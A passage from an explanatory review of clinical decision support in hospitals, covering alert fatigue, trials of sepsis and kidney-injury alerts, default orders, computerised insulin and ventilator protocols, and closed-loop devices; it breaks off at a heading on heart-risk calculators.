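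Patients' health changed much less than clinicians' actions. Thirty of the trials reported clinical results, such as the share of patients who reached a blood-pressure target, and the median gain was 0.3 percentage points. In an editorial published with the review, Sarkar called current performance "disappointing".

Even when an alert changes what clinicians do, its effect on patients' outcomes may be small. If a treatment prevents one bad outcome for every 20 patients who receive it, an alert that gets it to 5.8 more patients in every 100 will prevent 5.8 ÷ 20, or 0.29, bad outcomes per 100 patients. Detecting so small a change takes tens of thousands of patients, and most trials have not tried to. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System* (2024), by Chen, Wilson and colleagues, reviewed 106 randomised trials, most of them of simple alerts.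 In 60 of these trials, the main outcome measured only what clinicians did.

### Alert fatigue

Reminders can relieve overload, but too many can add to it. Alert fatigue is the tendency to disregard alerts, including important ones, because there are so many. A physician interviewed for *Clinical decision support must be useful, functional is not enough* said, "If a patient has 20 reminders, I just go past them quickly." Another physician never read the warnings about drug interactions because the system issued them too readily.

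Override rates are the usual evidence of alert fatigue. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports rates of up to 90% for drug-interaction alerts and lists low clinical relevance, poor visual design and inconsistent drug databases among the causes. The rate also depends heavily on how hard an alert is to ignore. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* gives figures from a hospital whose software checks prescriptions and issues alerts at three levels.

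| Level of alert | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 (1.0%) |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 (54.2%) |
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 (96.9%) |

The hospital issued about 100 reminders for every prescription that a reminder stopped. Differences in force do not fully explain the differences between alert levels, because the levels also covered different kinds of error. Most alerts about dose and quantity were warnings, whereas alerts about unsuitable reasons for prescribing were reminders because the hospital had downgraded them.

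Clinicians may develop alert fatigue because they see too many alerts or because the alerts are irrelevant. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) summarises a study by Ancker and colleagues that supports the first explanation, finding that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when they saw more alerts per patient visit. The same review describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which reviewers later judged clinically insignificant. After the centre chose its triggers more selectively, the number of alerts fell by 75% and clinicians accepted them more readily. This case doesn't show which cause was responsible, because the centre cut the number of alerts by removing irrelevant ones.

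*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians dismiss true warnings too. Some alerts are correct but appear at the wrong moment. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives the example of a prompt telling physicians to verify a new patient's home medicines, which appeared whenever a physician opened the task before the pharmacist had finished their part of it.

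Clinicians accept narrowly aimed alerts more often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers a warning that appeared only when a clinician prescribed certain anti-inflammatory painkillers to a patient whose genes slow the drugs' breakdown. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The override rate was 40% in both 2020 and 2024, so there was no sign that clinicians grew tired of the warning.

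Nearly all of the overrides concerned patients who had already had a drug of this kind. Clinicians overrode 845 of the 1,412 alerts for these patients (60%), but only 37 of the 949 alerts for other patients (4%). Many clinicians probably reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before could have it again. Whether or not that was safe, it is a judgement about the patient, so a hospital would be wrong to count these overrides as alert fatigue.

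Trials provide little evidence about alert fatigue because they usually add one alert and measure its effect. Of the 96 trials of alerts in the review by Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 14 measured alert fatigue in any way. Only six of the review's 106 trials mentioned what other decision support the site was using. An alert that worked when clinicians saw few others might have little effect when it is the tenth on the screen.

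### Two alerts that changed care

Two large trials tested alerts that used simple rules to detect a dangerous condition in patients on hospital wards. In the SCREEN trial, Arabi and colleagues (2024) tested an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in Saudi hospitals. Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* describes the trial's design and results in detail. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested an alert for a sudden loss of kidney function in six American hospitals. In both trials, the computer applied the same rule to the comparison patients but kept the alert hidden.

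Each pair of percentages in the table gives the figure for patients with a visible alert first. The figures for care in SCREEN cover only patients whose condition triggered the rule.

| | Sepsis alert (SCREEN) | Kidney-injury alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 60,055 ward admissions | 6,030 patients with the condition |
| Trigger | Two of three signs within 12 hours: abnormal breathing rate, low blood pressure, altered mental state | Blood creatinine up by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times its lowest level in the past seven days |
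| Who saw the alert | Nurses and physicians | Clinicians who could write orders |
| Intravenous fluids | 14.4% v 6.8% within 12 hours | 38.4% v 34.8% within 24 hours |
| Tests | Blood lactate, 14.2% v 10.3% | Urine analysis, 17.0% v 14.9% |
| Deaths | 3.2% v 3.1% in hospital by day 90 | 8.9% v 8.9% by day 14 |

The raw death rates show no benefit from either alert. But Arabi and colleagues estimated that sepsis screening had cut the risk of death by 15% (adjusted relative risk 0.85, confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93), or one death avoided for every 206 patients screened. The raw and adjusted results differ because the trial, like the COACH heart-failure trial, had a stepped-wedge design, so most unscreened patients came early and most screened patients came late. The COVID-19 pandemic began during the trial, which ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and 11.8% of screened patients had COVID-19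 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. After adjusting for the time period and the ward, Arabi and colleagues in effect estimated that about 3.7% of the screened patients would have died without the alert.

That estimate may be right, and a comparison that ignored the pandemic would be wrong, but the benefit depends entirely on how well the adjustment for the pandemic worked. Some other results were unfavourable. Emergency calls for patients in collapse were more common with the alert (1.0% against 0.6%), as were new dialysis and similar kidney treatment (4.5% against 3.6%) and infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics. The alert increased antibiotic treatment. Of the patients who triggered the rule, 80.8% on screened wards started a new antibiotic during their stay, compared with 72.2% on unscreened wards.

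The kidney trial's average result combined different results at teaching and non-teaching hospitals. At the four teaching hospitals, the death rate was slightly lower with the alert, though the difference could have been due to chance. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with an alert died within 14 days (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without one (8.6%). The death rate for such patients at those two hospitals had also been 8.6% in the two years before the trial.

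Wilson and colleagues thought the extra deaths were unlikely to be due to chance. They checked whether the additional fluids had overloaded patients, whether the type of clinician who received the alert mattered, and whether the hospitals were showing too many other alerts, but could not explain the difference. The alert may have distracted staff from more important work, or made them feel obliged to act when nothing was needed. Larger hospitals may also have had safeguards that caught the resulting mistakes.

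There are reasons for caution about the higher risk of death with alerts at non-teaching hospitals. The researchers had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. The non-teaching group was also small, with 765 patients and 92 deaths, and adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58. Wilson and colleagues call it premature to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status. The result is still hard to dismiss, because each patient was randomly assigned. The ethics boards had let the trial go ahead without patients' consent because they assumed an alert posed minimal risk, an assumption that Wilson and colleagues concluded was wrong.

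### Why the results differ

Much of the contrast probably comes from what clinicians could do in response to each alert. Sepsis has treatments that work better when started early, chiefly antibiotics and fluids. Acute kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment. The sepsis alert also came with staff training, and nurses and physicians were expected to acknowledge the alert and record an assessment, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research. The kidney alert offered a button for recording the diagnosis and a link to a set of low-risk tests. Its largest effect was on record-keeping, with clinicians entering the diagnosis for 70% of patients with the alert and 63% of those without it.

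Adding care recommendations to an alert for acute kidney injury may not improve patients' outcomes. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 2,208 patients in China that combined an alert with a bundle of recommended care. Clinicians diagnosed and treated the condition more often, but patients' kidney function and other outcomes did not improve. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found slightly more favourable results. Fewer patients went on to more severe kidney injury, although there was no reduction in deaths.

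Naming a specific action appears to help. A later trial, *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023), tested alerts for more than 5,000 patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make it worse. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reported that clinicians stopped more of these drugs and that one subgroup of patients did better. A benefit in one subgroup is weak evidence that the alerts improve patients' health, but the change in prescribing shows that an alert can influence a decision when it names a specific action.

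Trial design also explains part of the contrast. Wilson and colleagues randomised individual patients, so the same doctors treated patients with and without the alert. Doctors who learned from the alert to look for kidney injury could have done so for all their patients, which would have hidden part of its effect. In SCREEN, wards switched to the alert one after another, which limited this spillover but exposed the comparison to changes over time. The sepsis alert clearly changed treatment much more than the kidney alert did. It plausibly also saved lives, but that needs a second trial outside a pandemic.

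### Defaults

Alerts prompt clinicians to act, whereas a default takes effect unless they change it. Randomised trials have tested defaults for opioid prescriptions and for referral to palliative care, which aims to relieve the symptoms and distress of serious illness.

Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults*, randomised 36 clinics and emergency departments in New York. Half got a new order form for opioid painkillers with the quantity preset to 10 tablets. The old forms usually had the quantity set at 30 or left blank, and prescribers could change it on either version.

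The palliative-care trials automated a referral that doctors would otherwise have had to think of and order. Courtright, Madden and colleagues tested this at 11 American hospitals in *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (2024). The system ordered a consultation for patients aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure, unless the clinician cancelled it.

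In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) worked with 15 cancer clinics in Tennessee. Software scored each patient on risk factors that the researchers had adapted from a national guideline. In the clinics where offering palliative care was the default, doctors received a message about each patient who scored high enough and had 48 hours to opt out with a reason. Otherwise, a nurse telephoned the patient to offer a visit.

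| Trial | Effect on orders and visits | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Bachhuber and colleagues | Prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose by 7.6 points more than in the comparison sites | No clear change in repeat prescriptions, medical visits or hospital admissions within 30 days |
| Courtright and colleagues | 43.9% had a consultation, against 16.6% | Same length of stay and similar hospital mortality; more discharges to hospice and more do-not-resuscitate orders |
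| Parikh and colleagues | 43.9% had a visit, against 8.3% | Same quality of life; chemotherapy or similar treatment in the last 14 days of life for 6 of 92 patients who died, against 14 of 87 |

The palliative-care defaults had much larger effects than the opioid default, probably because they saved doctors more work. A doctor writing an opioid prescription already has the form open and a quantity in mind, and can change the number in seconds. Without a default, a doctor referring a cancer patient to palliative care has to recognise that the patient is suitable, raise a difficult subject and place the order. The Tennessee default removed all of these steps for the doctor, and a nurse had the conversation instead. The trial therefore tested a default combined with a staffed service, and a pre-ticked box alone might have had less effect.

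Few doctors refused the referrals. In Tennessee they opted out for 31 of 296 patients, and in Courtright's trial they cancelled fewer than 10% of the default orders, according to HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain*. Low refusal suggests that doctors found the referrals acceptable, but it can also mean that they did not read the message. Most patients who missed a consultation did so for reasons other than a doctor's refusal. In Tennessee, 99 of the 265 patients whose doctors had not objected did not agree to a visit. HealthDay reports that staffing may explain why only about half of the hospital patients had the consultation the system had ordered.

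The main outcome in Courtright's trial was the length of hospital stay, which hardly changed. The median was 4.9 days with the default and 5 days without it, according to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. HealthDay reports that stays were almost 10% shorter for patients who had a consultation because of the default. Both findings can be true, because the default led to consultations for about 27 more patients in every 100, and a 10% reduction for 27% of patients is a reduction of under 3% overall. The trial could have missed an effect of that size, since its confidence interval ran from a 3.5% reduction to a 2.5% increase.

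It is also unclear which results count as benefits to patients. A do-not-resuscitate order helps the patient only if it reflects what the patient wants. In Tennessee, fewer dying patients had cancer treatment in their last two weeks, which guidelines regard as better care. But that result is based on 20 patients in all, and many of the patients asked about their quality of life did not complete the follow-up questionnaires.

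### What the opioid trial can and cannot show

The comparison sites mattered in the opioid trial because prescribing was changing in both groups of sites. The share of prescriptions for 10 tablets or fewer rose from 38.3% to 54.1% at the sites with the new default, a gain of 15.8 points. It also rose from 28.4% to 36.0% at the other sites, where the form had not changed. The difference between these gains is 8.2 points, or 7.6 after adjustment for differences between sites, prescribers and patients, so about half of the gain at the sites with the new default would have happened without it.

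The effect on the number of tablets is less certain. Bachhuber and colleagues estimated that the default cut the average prescription by 2.1 tablets. But before adjustment, the average fell by 21% at the sites with the default (from 32.2 to 25.3 tablets) and by 23% at the others (from 45.1 to 34.7). A few very large prescriptions raise these averages, so the adjustment matters more for the averages than for the share of small prescriptions.

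A default can also increase the quantity prescribed. *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (2026) describes an emergency department that removed a default of 20 tablets, so that prescribers had to choose a number each time. The average prescription of one common opioid fell by 15%, which suggests that the default had led some of them to prescribe more than they otherwise would have. However, this was a before-and-after study, and the fall was larger at the comparison sites in New York, which had not changed their forms.

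Smaller prescriptions could leave some patients in pain. Overall, patients at the sites with the 10-tablet default were no more likely to need a repeat prescription. In an exploratory analysis, however, the default's effect on repeat prescriptions was 4.8 points higher among patients prescribed the more tightly controlled opioids than among those prescribed other opioids, and its effect on emergency visits was 1.7 points higher. Ten tablets may have been too few for some patients prescribed the more tightly controlled opioids.

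### How many alternatives to list

Record systems also influence clinicians through the choices they list. An alert may suggest one alternative to the clinician's plan or several, and a 1995 study by Redelmeier and Shafir gives designers a reason to keep the list short. Doctors in the study read a case of hip pain in which the existing plan was to refer the patient to a surgeon. When they were offered one drug to try as well, 47% chose it. When they were offered two, only 28% chose either. The researchers concluded that the harder choice had led doctors to stay with the existing plan, an effect known as status-quo bias.

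In *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 402 American physicians and got the opposite result. They updated the hip case and added one in which a patient with back pain asks for more of an opioid and an alert suggests an anti-inflammatory drug instead. Physicians who saw one alternative chose it in 44% of decisions, and those who saw two or more chose one of them in 62%. The effect was larger in the back-pain case (30.5% against 56.4%) than in the hip case (57.5% against 67.8%).

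Adding more alternatives after the second made no difference. In the back-pain case, 55.2% of physicians moved away from the opioid with two alternatives, 58.8% with three and 55.2% with four. This helps to rule out random clicking, which would have raised the share from two-thirds with two alternatives to four-fifths with four. Altinger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have grouped the options into anti-inflammatory drugs and everything else, and taken a longer list of one kind as an implied recommendation. They cite an earlier experiment by Tannenbaum and colleagues that also changed only the layout. When the less desirable, more aggressive treatments shared one line and the preferred ones each had their own, doctors were 11 percentage points less likely to choose an aggressive treatment.

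RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making* (2025) reproduces the trial's press release, which describes the alternatives as better options and two alternatives as a "sweet spot". The trial measured how many physicians changed course, but it could not measure whether the change was an improvement, because Altinger and colleagues wrote the cases so that staying with the existing plan was also reasonable. They also told the physicians that there was no single right answer. Every alternative was an anti-inflammatory drug with similar risks and benefits, so the result may not hold for a list that mixes drugs with exercise or physiotherapy. The physicians were also answering an online survey, without a patient in the room or other alerts to clear.

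## Computerised protocols that give the next step

An explicit computerised protocol gives the clinician one instruction, such as a new insulin dose, rather than a list of options, and gives another when the patient's next measurement arrives. *Development and implementation of explicit computerized protocols for mechanical ventilation in children* (Jouvet, Hernert and Wysocki, 2011) describes how this works for ventilators, the machines that breathe for patients in intensive care. The software takes in data about the patient, applies if-then rules and displays an instruction. In the paper's example, if blood oxygen saturation is below 88%, the instruction is to raise the oxygen in the gas supply by 10%. A patient on 50% oxygen with a saturation of 86% would go up to 60%.

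One rule of this kind is not enough. The people who write the protocol also have to decide in advance how soon the oxygen can be raised again, and what should happen to a patient who is already on 100% oxygen with a saturation still below 88%.

### An insulin dose, step by step

Critically ill patients often develop high blood glucose, even without diabetes, and receive insulin through a drip. Intermountain Healthcare, a hospital group based in Utah, manages the drip with software called eProtocol-insulin. Lanspa, Dickerson and colleagues (2014), in *Coefficient of glucose variation is independently associated with mortality*, give its formula for the first dose:

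starting rate (units per hour) = 0.0126 × blood glucose (mg/dL) × weight (kg) ÷ 70

At a glucose of 200, the formula gives 2.5 units an hour for a patient who weighs 70 kg and 3.6 for one who weighs 100 kg.

Blagev, Hirshberg and colleagues (2012), in *The evolution of eProtocols that enable reproducible clinical research and care methods*, describe a single screen that shows the nurse the recommended dose in the middle, beside a countdown to the next blood test. The nurse accepts the dose, or declines it and gives a reason.

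After the next test, the software calculates a new insulin rate from the current rate, how fast the glucose is changing and how far it is from the target. If the glucose is below the target range, the following test is due after one hour instead of two. If the glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the protocol stops the insulin and recommends a concentrated sugar solution.

The rules do not fit a patient who receives liquid food in large separate portions. Suppose this patient's glucose is steady at 115 mg/dL on 2.5 units of insulin an hour, and a feed raises it to 200. The formula would increase the dose as if the patient had been getting too little insulin. The higher dose would still be running when the effect of the feed wore off, and the patient's glucose could fall dangerously low. This is probably why Intermountain's clinicians stop the protocol for patients fed this way.

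### Alan Morris's programme

Alan Morris, an intensive-care physician at LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City, and his colleagues began building these protocols in 1985. They needed the first one for a clinical trial of a machine that removes carbon dioxide from the blood outside the body, because differences in how individual doctors set the ventilators could have obscured the machine's effect. Fourteen people, including lung specialists, nurses and a respiratory therapist, came to the first meeting on the rules. They based the rules on published trials where they could and otherwise argued until they agreed on a reasonable strategy.

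The first version took about three years to get working and came with a training manual of about 20 pages. The group then moved the software to personal computers for trials in other hospitals and wrote protocols for intravenous fluids and blood glucose. By 2010 the software had a web version with a single help screen.

Blagev and colleagues, who include Morris, concede that much of the logic does not come from randomised trials. For example, no trial has tested whether to recheck a patient's glucose after one hour or two when it has risen from 138 to 178 and the nurse has just increased the insulin by one unit an hour. A doctor at the bedside would also have to guess. The protocol makes everyone use the same guess, which the group then revises based on the results.

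An agreed strategy can still be wrong. The group built the insulin protocol after a Belgian trial of surgical patients found fewer deaths with a glucose target of 80 to 110 mg/dL (4.6% against 8%). A much larger trial, NICE-SUGAR, later found that this target led to more deaths within 90 days than a target below 180, so the protocol had probably harmed some patients. Doctors could change the target because it was a number in the software, and Lanspa and colleagues report that most soon switched to a range of 90 to 140. The error would have been harder to find and correct if it had been a habit spread across hundreds of doctors.

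### The case for detailed rules

McDonald saw in his clinic that there were too many facts for one person to keep track of, and Morris (2003), in *Treatment algorithms and protocolized care*, sees the same problem in intensive care. Jouvet and colleagues write that a person can hold about seven items in mind at once, and that each patient has hundreds of variables. Clinicians rely on different facts and different experience, so similar patients get different treatment for no good reason. Written guidelines don't prevent this, because they leave each clinician to fill the gaps.

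Blagev and colleagues add that experience does little to correct these differences. Most treatment choices have effects too small for any one doctor to notice, so doctors keep their habits and teach them to trainees. If everyone follows the same rules, a hospital can at least measure the results and test a change.

Morris answers the usual objection, that protocols are rigid and patients differ, by saying that the patient's own data determine each instruction. Doctors following the same protocol will give a patient the same insulin dose, but the dose will vary from patient to patient with weight and glucose level. He was still arguing for automating evidence-based care twenty years later, in a talk listed in *2023 MCBK global meeting* (2024).

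Morris's reply works only for facts that the rules use. The starting formula adjusts for weight and glucose but not for a large feed due in an hour. Morris accepts that clinicians must judge whether a patient belongs to the group for which the rules were developed. His example is neurosurgical patients, for whom the usual signs that a breathing tube can come out are less reliable. He objects to clinicians refusing a validated instruction because of an opinion, which he thinks often has no evidence.

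That distinction is hard to apply at the bedside. A nurse who thinks a dose looks too high may be acting on a hunch, or may have noticed something about the patient that the software does not record. The best solution is to collect the reasons for each refusal. Morris's group did this and used the reasons to revise the rules.

### Where the 95% comes from

Morris wrote in 2003 that clinicians in multicentre trials complied with detailed protocols 90 to 95% of the time, citing three trials. In *Efficacy of computerized decision support for mechanical ventilation* (1999), East, Heermann and colleagues randomised 200 patients with severe lung failure at ten American centres. The ARDS Network's trial of 2000 compared small breaths with larger ones rather than testing computerised advice. McKinley and colleagues (2001) tested computerised ventilator support in injured patients. McKinley and Sailors,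 both on that team, had also worked on East's trial.

Later figures come from the same programme. *Multicenter validation of a computer-based clinical decision support tool for glucose control* covers 148 adults and children on eProtocol-insulin. *A replicable method for blood glucose control in critically Ill patients*, by Morris, Orme and Truwit, reports compliance of 91 to 98% with the same software. An earlier study by Randolph, Clemmer and colleagues, *Evaluation of compliance with a computerized protocol* (1998), looked at nine patients being weaned from a ventilator.

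| Study | What the protocol controlled | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Randolph and colleagues | Withdrawal of ventilator support | 1,321 of 1,394 (94.8%) |
| East and colleagues | Ventilator settings | 94% of 38,546 |
| *Multicenter validation* | Insulin | 11,773 of 12,645 (93.1%) |

The acceptance rates are consistent and based on many instructions. In East's trial, the software issued one about every 50 minutes. But people who had helped to build the protocols ran most of these studies, and the doctors involved had usually agreed to the approach beforehand. The insulin validation admitted only patients whose doctors already intended to bring glucose down to normal. In Intermountain's ordinary care, doctors chose whether to use eProtocol-insulin, so the acceptance rate leaves out any doctor who disliked the protocol and never switched it on. Lanspa and colleagues do not know how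 many patients were treated without it.

Adherence to written guidance is much lower and far more variable. *Barriers to Protocol Adherence in Emergency Departments and Evidence-Based Strategies* (Morosan, Popa and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found adherence rates from 0% to 98% in emergency departments. It also cites a study of 618 hospitals in 62 countries, in which only 19% of patients with sepsis received every step of the recommended three-hour bundle and 36% received every step of the six-hour bundle.

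The 19% is the share of patients for whom staff completed every step, whereas the protocol studies behind the 95% counted each instruction separately. If a bundle has four steps and staff complete each of them two-thirds of the time, they will complete all four for only about 20% of patients. The fairer figure to compare with 95% is therefore closer to two-thirds than to one-fifth. The gap is still wide, and the explicit rules probably explain some of it.

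### Good rules, or clinicians who no longer check

An acceptance rate of 95%, like a low override rate, could mean either that the rules are good or that clinicians have stopped checking them. Randolph's study also counted the protocol's mistakes and found that 52 of the 1,394 instructions were wrong. Software faults caused 24 of these, faulty logic 21 and users' misunderstandings seven. Staff did not follow 73 instructions, which could have included all of the wrong ones or none, so the overall rate can't distinguish between the two explanations.

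| | Correct instructions followed | Wrong instructions followed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff caught every wrong instruction | 1,321 of 1,342 (98.4%) | 0 of 52 | 94.8% |
| Staff caught no wrong instruction | 1,269 of 1,342 (94.6%) | 52 of 52 | 94.8% |

There is some evidence that staff were judging the instructions rather than accepting them by habit. Of the 42 they refused outright, 23 were to take out the breathing tube, the hardest step to undo. The study contains no similar evidence for the hundreds of small changes to ventilator pressure.

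The clinical results suggest that the rules were reasonably good. Morris and colleagues report that the share of glucose measurements within target rose from 21% to 39% when eProtocol-insulin replaced a simple guideline, and from 28% to 42% when it replaced a paper protocol. Blagev and colleagues found that most of eProtocol-insulin's instructions fell within the range of choices made by six experienced intensive-care doctors. In East's trial, patients on the protocol had less organ failure and less lung damage from overstretching, but survival and time in intensive care were no better. The trial scored 4 out of 10 in PEDro, a database that rates trials of physical treatments, partly because the two groups were not comparable at the start.

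Neither good results nor high acceptance proves that clinicians were checking the instructions. In the insulin protocol's validation, clinicians accepted 93% of the instructions, though only 48% of glucose values were in the target range. The instructions also aimed for normal glucose, a goal that NICE-SUGAR later discredited.

A hospital could find out whether staff check the protocol's instructions by reporting acceptance rates separately for right and wrong ones. An expert would need to judge each instruction without knowing what the staff did, or the hospital could run a simulation with planted errors, as in the experiments on automation bias. Software logs could also record whether clinicians opened the patient's results before accepting an instruction, and how long that took. If, over several months, staff accepted wrong instructions more often as they got used to the tool, but accepted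 right ones at the same rate, they had probably stopped checking.

The importance of checking an instruction depends on the harm an error could do. If an insulin dose is slightly too high, the next blood test will usually show it and the protocol will lower the dose, but removing a breathing tube too early can cause an emergency. Staff could sensibly save their scrutiny for decisions like that, and they would still accept about 95% of instructions.

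### What the software saves nurses from

A clinician who refuses an instruction has to work out an alternative, and people make mistakes when they do this by hand. Rosen, Romig and colleagues (2021) measured how often this happens in *Smart agent system for insulin infusion protocol management*. Nurses at their hospital adjusted insulin with a paper protocol. They looked up the current and previous glucose values, calculated the hourly change, found an instruction in one table and the size of the adjustment in a second, and then raised or lowered the current insulin rate by that amount.

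The researchers built software that fetched the values and calculated the dose. The nurse could accept or change the dose before confirming it at the pump. Twenty critical-care nurses each worked through 12 simulated cases, six with the paper protocol and six with the software. They entered the wrong dose in 20 of 120 cases on paper (17%) and in none of the 120 with the software. They were also faster with the software, averaging 54 seconds instead of 83.

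In six of the mistakes on paper, the nurse changed the dose in the wrong direction, and in five the nurse left it alone when it should have changed. Twelve of the 20 wrong doses were too low and eight were too high. The largest error was a dose four units an hour too low.

The result is strong evidence about arithmetic but little evidence about judgement, because Rosen and colleagues counted any departure from the protocol's dose as an error and left out cases in which the nurse would have needed to pause the insulin or abandon the protocol. The nurses made no errors with the software in 120 cases, which means they accepted its dose every time, but the study included no case in which accepting it was a mistake. Rosen and colleagues also left out the second nurse who normally double-checks the dose, which probably made the paper method look worse than it is in practice.

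### Why clinicians depart from "Wake Up and Breathe"

Clinicians follow some protocols much less often, even when they agree with them. "Wake Up and Breathe" is a written protocol for taking patients off ventilators. Each day, a nurse stops sedation to see whether the patient can tolerate being awake. A respiratory therapist then withdraws the ventilator's help to see whether the patient can breathe alone. If both tests go well, the team decides whether to remove the breathing tube. In clinical trials, the protocol shortened time on the ventilator and reduced deaths, yet often fewer than half of eligible patients receive both steps.

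For *Investigating Why Clinicians Deviate from Standards of Care* (2024), Yildirim, Zlotnikov and colleagues observed three American intensive care units for 47 hours and interviewed 17 nurses and therapists. They never saw staff carry out the protocol as written. The staff mostly supported it, whereas earlier research had blamed disagreement with the protocol. They put it off because they were unsure which patients qualified, when the therapist would arrive or whether the doctor wanted it done. The two trials take an hour or more and should be finished before the morning ward round, while nurses are also giving medicines and examining patients. Staff did the tasks they were sure about first, and a trial not done before the round often waited until the next day.

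The study does not grade the departures, but the reasons staff gave make it possible to separate them.

| What staff did | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|
| Kept a patient sedated because the nurse had to take another patient for a scan | Yes; a patient waking up with a breathing tube needs someone there |
| Waited for the ward round to ask the doctor about an unclear case | Yes for that patient, though the delay often cost a day |
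| Began the breathing trial without waiting for the nurse to stop sedation | Partly; it saved the therapist time, but a drowsy patient may fail |
| Left "a touch of sedation" running for comfort | Disputed among the staff themselves |
| Stopped one sedating drug but left fentanyl running because it is a painkiller | No; fentanyl can also suppress breathing |

Some care was recorded as departing from the protocol when it had not. The record system prompted for the trial at about 9 a.m. and allowed two hours for a response. If a therapist recorded a reason for waiting and then did the trial in the afternoon, the system did not count it. It also counted a sedation trial only when the nurse entered both a start and a stop, so a patient who needed no more sedation could be recorded as a failure. This was part of the reason one unit had a very low compliance score. When adherence to a written protocol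 appears low, a good deal of the care counted as non-adherent may therefore have been correct.

An explicit computerised version could remove much of the uncertainty. It could check the record for reasons to exclude a patient, name the drugs to stop and fix the length of the breathing trial, which one therapist complained some doctors kept extending by another hour. But software would not bring the nurse and the therapist to the bedside at the same time. Morris's protocols mostly require one person to change one setting on a machine, whereas "Wake Up and Breathe" requires two people with separate schedules to act in sequence. This difference probably explains part of the gap between 95% acceptance and the figures for written protocols, however detailed the rules are.

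### Devices that carry out the step themselves

The protocols described so far are what engineers call open loop, meaning that a person has to act on the instruction. In a closed loop, the device changes the treatment itself, and the clinician supervises and can step in. Morris limited his 2003 argument to tools whose output a clinician always accepts or rejects, so the acceptance figures do not carry over to closed loops.

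The trials that Jouvet and colleagues describe date from 2011 or earlier, and most were small. In 1988 Dugdale and colleagues used a device to adjust the oxygen supply of seven newborn babies with breathing failure. Their blood oxygen was close to its target 75% of the time with the device and 45% with manual control. The device needed a probe in an artery, which was too invasive for wide use.

Claure and colleagues later ran a multicentre trial with a sensor on the skin. Preterm babies on ventilators spent one day under automatic oxygen control and one day under staff control, in random order. The device kept their oxygen saturation in the intended range for longer and reduced the time with too much oxygen, which can harm preterm babies. It also caused more frequent episodes of mildly low oxygen (saturation between 80% and 86%). Two days of readings were not enough to establish how much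 harm each kind of episode does, and so whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

Dräger's SmartCare automates much of taking a patient off a ventilator. It lowers the pressure support in steps, keeps breathing within set limits, runs the breathing trial and recommends separation. Staff still decide whether to remove the tube. In a trial at one centre, 15 children treated with SmartCare came off the ventilator sooner than 15 who had usual care, and had no more failures. Jouvet and colleagues call for a larger trial because studies in adults suggest that the benefit varies between units. The benefit may well be greater where staff have less time to adjust the ventilator, just as reminders help most where clinicians have been missing the recommended care.

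Looking only at the average also makes it easy to miss patients whom the rules do not suit. Among the first 20 children treated with SmartCare, the median child spent 91% of the time within the limits that specialists had set for comfortable breathing, but one child spent only 0.7%. A nurse given hourly instructions for that child would have had repeated chances to refuse them, whereas a closed loop makes the changes itself, so somebody has to notice that it is failing.

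Manufacturers design the devices to act only within the alarm limits that staff have set on the ventilator, and to stop if data are missing. Misleading data are harder to detect. Hamilton Medical's IntelliVent, for instance, adjusts ventilation partly according to the carbon dioxide level in the patient's breath. In the acute phase of illness, this level can differ widely from the level in the blood, and the software will make the wrong change unless it detects patients with this mismatch.

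The commercial systems that Jouvet and colleagues reviewed did not report when clinicians refused a recommendation. Morris's group had used that information to correct its insulin rules. Without it, a manufacturer would struggle to learn which patients its rules had not worked for, and a hospital could not calculate an acceptance rate.

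## Whether more sophisticated tools have more influence

More sophisticated tools have more influence if clinicians who see the same cases on the same screen move further towards a learned model's advice than towards a fixed formula's. A hospital that replaces a formula with a model cannot easily tell whether sophistication changed clinicians' decisions, because the new tool may also look different, cover different patients and be labelled "AI".

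A tool's sophistication could affect its influence in two ways. A learned model may be right more often than simple rules, which gives clinicians who weigh its advice more reason to accept it. Clinicians may also think better or worse of advice because they believe an advanced system produced it. The Indonesian heart-risk trial comes closest to testing the effect of better advice, because the doctors did not know which tool represented AI. Other experiments test the effect of clinicians' beliefs by putting different labels on identical advice.

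### Two heart-risk calculators on the same screen

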